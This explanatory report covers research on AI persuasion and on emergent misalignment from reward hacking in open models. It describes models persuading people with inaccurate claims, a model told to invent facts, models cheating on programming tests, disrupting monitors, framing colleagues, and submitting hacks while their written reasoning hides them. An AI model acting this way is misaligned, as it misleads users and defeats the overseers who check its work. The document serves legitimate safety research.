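By the team's measure, 81% of the claims the models made to people were accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated every claim from 0 to 100, and the team counted those at 50 or below as inaccurate. On a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (*r* = 0.84).

However, accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The reward model also lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by about 2 points.

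To estimate what someone could achieve by combining every method, the team used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations it expected to be the most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had begun by disagreeing, the effect was about 26 points. The most persuasive conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30.0% were inaccurate. The overall average was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. Multiplying these gives a rough number of false claims per conversation:

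22.5 × 0.300 ≈ 6.8

5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9

A participant in one of the most persuasive conversations therefore read about seven times as many false claims as usual, and about 16 true ones instead of 5.

To test whether false claims made models more persuasive, the team told Llama-3.1-405B to make up information whenever that would help. The instruction did not make it significantly more persuasive, and its measured effect was 0.73 points lower. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points over the ordinary prompt to supply facts, so the test shows little about how persuasive a model that lied freely could be. Comparing all the conditions in the three experiments gives better evidence. For a given total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. The false claims seem to be a by-product of models producing many claims.

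### Against expert persuaders

Several of the same researchers, without Black, later compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and gave them the prompt to supply facts. The models' human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

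| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of such workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations, but they still lost. The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to roughly their length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

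This strengthens the earlier explanation, because here the researchers deliberately limited how much the AI could write. The limit also made its messages shorter and slower, so it does not isolate the effect of the number of claims. But when the researchers analysed claims and words together, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

Worryingly, participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims. The share of such claims had almost no correlation (*r* = 0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so inventing facts may neither help nor hurt a propagandist.

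In a further experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. However, the canvassers could only use text, and they may do better in person.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues released 24 example conversations. AISI does not allow researchers to share the rest with third parties, partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could be used to train persuasion models. The 2025 team had given only privacy as its reason for withholding conversations.

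### How long the effect lasts, and where

All these figures describe opinions minutes after a conversation. In the first of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again a month after their nine-minute conversations. In one set of conversations with GPT-4o, the effect had fallen from 8.80 points to 3.17 (36% remained). In another, it had fallen from 8.99 to 3.75 (42% remained).

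The paper's supplement also covers participants who only read a 200-word message from GPT-4o. Their views shifted by 6.05 points at first and by 3.00 after a month. Conversation was clearly more persuasive on the day, but its advantage was almost gone a month later. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages even at the outset, in two American studies. Hackenburg and colleagues had far more participants, so their result for the immediate effect is probably more reliable, but it remains doubtful whether conversation has a lasting advantage.

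The newer models' effects also faded. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

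A paid survey is also a favourable setting for persuasion. The 2025 participants were not a representative sample of the UK, although weighting the analysis of model size by age, sex and education to match the census hardly changed the results. Weighting cannot correct for everyone having agreed to take part in a study and being paid for it. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may not want long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot in ordinary life, and those conversations were the most persuasive.

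Outside a survey, people may also hear that the chatbot is biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1, which tried to correct an economic misconception each of them held. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party made people less willing to listen to it and reduced the correction by 28%, so most of the effect remained.

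## Reproducing misalignment from reward hacking in open models

In 2022, Black and his EleutherAI colleagues hoped that open weights would help people study alignment. At AISI in 2026, Black used other developers' open models to study how training can make a model misaligned.

The work concerns reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case, in which a boat in a racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Language models can also reward hack in programming tasks, where automatic tests usually decide the reward.

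The main worry about models that cheat on programming tests is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated situations. Researchers first demonstrated it by training models to write insecure code, after which some of the models gave malicious advice and said that humans should be enslaved. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking could have the same effect. Their models learned to hack in programming environments that Anthropic used to train its products, and then misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users.

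Other researchers did not have the weights or training details of Anthropic's model, Claude, so they could not check this directly or tell whether the result applied to language models in general.

### Building the model organisms

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and tools. Satvik Golechha and Black are equal first authors, and Joseph Bloom is the third author. All three worked in AISI's Model Transparency team. They credit Claude Opus 4.6 with running most of the experiments and writing most of the code.

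They wanted a model organism, a model deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study the fault. They thought a good one should have a fault that is likely and dangerous in real systems, acquire it in a way that could plausibly happen, and be cheap to make. Anthropic's method appealed to them because it changes ordinary training very little. Text about reward hacking could easily get into a model's pretraining data, and may already have.

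The team used two sizes of Olmo 3, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 20 billion and 120 billion. Olmo's developers publish its training data and copies of the model from every stage of training, so the team could start from a version with no post-training. OpenAI released only post-trained versions of GPT-OSS.

A model is unlikely to find a hack without prior information about it, so the team supplied that information in one of two ways. In the prompted version, the instructions described the hacks in plain English and told the model not to use them. In the other version, the team trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents that discussed the hacks, such as fake news articles, research papers and blog posts. It then briefly trained the model to follow instructions and left the hacks out of its prompts. When asked general questions about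 reward hacking, the models trained on the documents mentioned the specific hacks 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for the original models. But they hardly ever used the hacks until reinforcement learning began.

For that stage, the team chose programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, and left three known flaws in the scoring. Passing the tests earned 4 points, and setting out the reasoning in the right format earned 1. The model made a group of attempts at each problem, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If seven of eight attempts fail but have the right format, and the eighth passes by hacking, the average is (7 × 1 + 5) / 8 = 1.5. The hack then scores 3.5 points above average and each honest failure 0.5 below. If all eight fail in the same way, their scores are equal and training has nothing to reinforce. The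 models trained on documents therefore learned to hack only after the team encouraged them to try more varied answers.

As a control, the team trained other copies the same way but disabled the hacks, so only a real solution could pass.

### How misaligned the models became

The team took six misalignment evaluations from the Anthropic study. They include questions from the original research on emergent misalignment, questions about the model's attitude to alignment, and scenarios in which it can disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. The other two are questions about the model's goals and an offer to help it escape its developer's control.

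Anthropic's automatic judges worked badly on small open models, and often scored confused answers as malicious. One gave helpful safety advice a score of 17 out of 100 because it mentioned firearms. The team replaced them all with Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to count only clear cases such as deliberate harm or power-seeking. It also dropped two evaluations from its results. In the one that asked about goals, many open models answered that they had none, which the old judge had counted against them. In the one that offered an escape, most could not decode the cipher in the offer.

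With prompts, all four models learned to hack at most of the settings the team tried. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to and neither GPT-OSS model did. These are the percentages of misaligned answers in the most misaligned prompted runs and in all the document runs that learned to hack:

| Run | Original study's questions | Alignment questions | Monitor disruption | Framing a colleague | Reported average |
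|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B, prompted | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 18.0 | 4.3 |
| Olmo-32B, prompted | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Olmo-7B, documents, first run | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 12.8 |
| Olmo-7B, documents, second run | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Olmo-32B, documents, first run | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Olmo-32B, documents, second run | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.7 |

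The average for the first Olmo-7B document run is

(2.5 + 5.5 + 4.0 + 65.0) / 6 = 77 / 6 ≈ 12.8

The division by six suggests that the two dropped evaluations still count as zeros. The evaluation for framing a colleague accounts for 65 of the 77 points, or 84%, and the other three scores average 4%. Framing a colleague in two-thirds of trials is certainly misbehavior, but it is much narrower than the general misalignment Anthropic described.

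It is also unclear how much of the misbehaviour comes from hacking. The Olmo-7B control, which could not hack, drifted towards misalignment too, so the increase in the most misaligned document run is not clearly significant, although the increase for Olmo-32B is. One of the researchers told a reader that, in the prompted version, Olmo-7B had not learned to hack at the lowest setting of a training penalty, yet the run listed for that setting averages 4.0%, almost the same as the Olmo-7B run in the table. The documents themselves also made Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B significantly more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its model.

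Anthropic had also found that telling a model during training that hacking was acceptable stopped the misalignment from spreading. In Golechha and colleagues' version, models trained with such prompts were among the most misaligned, but the differences were small and uncertain, and the team drew no firm conclusion.

The team's explanations for the weaker result are mostly guesses about the models. Larger models might generalise more, and Claude may have a stronger sense of its own character or associate hacking more strongly with wrongdoing. When the team trained Olmo-32B on insecure code, the original method for inducing emergent misalignment, its average rose by only about 4 points. This supports the idea that the models matter, as Olmo may be less prone to emergent misalignment whatever the method.

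### Hacking without reasoning about it

Models like these write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor that text for signs of cheating. While reading transcripts, the team noticed that some models wrote an honest attempt at the problem and then submitted a hack. This was more common when training included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its starting point. For each token, the penalty is on average

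β × log(*p*_new / *p*_old)

where *p*_old is the probability that the original model gave the token, *p*_new is its probability now, and β sets the strength. With β = 0.02, a token that has become ten times as likely costs 0.02 × 2.3, or about 0.05. That is tiny next to the 4 points for passing the tests, but it applies to every token. Reasoning about a hack uses words that the original model would seldom have written at that point, while an ordinary attempt at the problem costs little. Because the same few hacks worked on every problem, a model could memorise them and submit one whatever its reasoning said.

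The first evidence was limited, but the same three researchers tested the effect further in a June 2026 follow-up from UK AISI. The effect appeared in all three repeated runs of Olmo-32B. In Qwen-2.5-32B, another open model, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty, and nearly all was unfaithful with it. Applying the penalty only to the final answer roughly halved the problem, and adding a small penalty for unfaithful reasoning almost removed it. The researchers warn that rewarding faithful reasoning directly might have side effects they have not found.

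Models that reasoned openly about hacking were about three times as misaligned as those that did not. The researchers suggest that a model may learn more from its cheating when it reasons about it. If so, developers face an awkward choice, because the models whose cheating is easiest to monitor may also learn the most from it. The researchers tested only a few models and three simple hacks, and they do not know whether leading developers use this penalty.

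### A contrary result

In June 2026 researchers in the MATS mentoring programme reported a similar experiment in which reward hacking produced essentially no emergent misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion weights, and GPT-OSS-120B. The designs differed in several ways:

| | AISI | MATS researchers |
|---|---|---|
| How models learned of the hacks | Prompts, documents or both | Trial and error |
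| Training tasks | Competitive programming with three fixed flaws | Varied programming tasks with many flaws |
| KL penalty | None in some runs, up to 0.1 in others | None |
| Judge | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Misalignment | Inconsistent | Close to zero |

Both models hacked frequently after training, including on some unfamiliar tasks. But training made almost no difference to their results on tests of character or on the same six evaluations from Anthropic. Kimi sometimes disrupted the monitor, but it had also done so before training. Adding a prompt that called hacking evil did not change these results. The prompt was intended to make the model see itself as bad when it disobeyed.

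The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The only model both tested is GPT-OSS-120B, and AISI also found little misalignment in it after prompted training. When AISI accidentally combined prompts with documents, the model became significantly less misaligned. Most of AISI's positive results come from Olmo, which the MATS researchers did not test. They could still make GPT-OSS-120B misaligned by training it directly on bad examples.

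The later experiment counts against two of AISI's ideas. Golechha and colleagues had suggested that a wider variety of hacks would prevent memorisation and so cause more misalignment, but the MATS researchers used a wider variety and found less misalignment. GPT-OSS-120B also often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, so reasoning openly about hacking is evidently not enough to cause emergent misalignment. The MATS researchers suggest that documents about hacking may prepare a model to see it as a character trait, while a model that discovers hacks by itself only learns a set of tricks. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic and AISI both found some misalignment with prompts alone.

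Varied training may still encourage reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn reward and does that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. A reward-seeker may behave well if it expects a grader to catch cheating. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a mathematical toy model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make some of a model's traits more common. The MATS models sought reward more than before, but mainly where the scoring was obvious or resembled their training.

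Evidence from other models is also mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) found that later checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 followed the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or developers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same test to published checkpoints of Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

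### What the team released

AISI's team published its hackable environments, synthetic documents, evaluation code, prompts and training settings, along with some of the trained models and their transcripts. It withheld the training code because it depended on AISI's internal systems, but wrote a guide to repeating the work with public software. Readers soon used the release, and one found that a model with its reasoning deleted still hacked in 20 out of 20 attempts, which supports the idea that it had memorised the hacks. The MATS researchers released their models but share their full environments only on request, because they feared that AI companies might train on public ones without checking them.

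Black's other open release from this period is *vLLM-Lens*, which extends vLLM, a widely used program for running language models quickly, with tools for examining models while they run. Researchers can use it to record a model's activations, apply probes (simple classifiers that look for signs of behavior such as lying), or steer the model by adding a chosen direction to its activations. The polytope lens was an attempt to find the right units for explaining a network, but recording, probing and steering can be useful without a full explanation.

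In a test with a 30-billion-parameter model on one GPU, vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than the standard Hugging Face library, 10.6 times faster than a version of the interpretability tool nnsight, and 44.8 times faster than another, TransformerLens. The developers ran the test on the cluster they had tuned their software for, and they note that a forthcoming version of nnsight is about as fast on one GPU. The ability to run very large models may be a more lasting advantage. vLLM-Lens can spread a model over several servers, and it ran three lie-detection probes on 371 examples with Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes. Other researchers found signs that Kimi K2.5 could tell when it was being evaluated but did not find them in smaller models, so some behaviour may appear only at that scale.

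The tool is less flexible than the alternatives because it works only with the running list of numbers passed between a model's layers. Its MIT licence lets anyone extend it.
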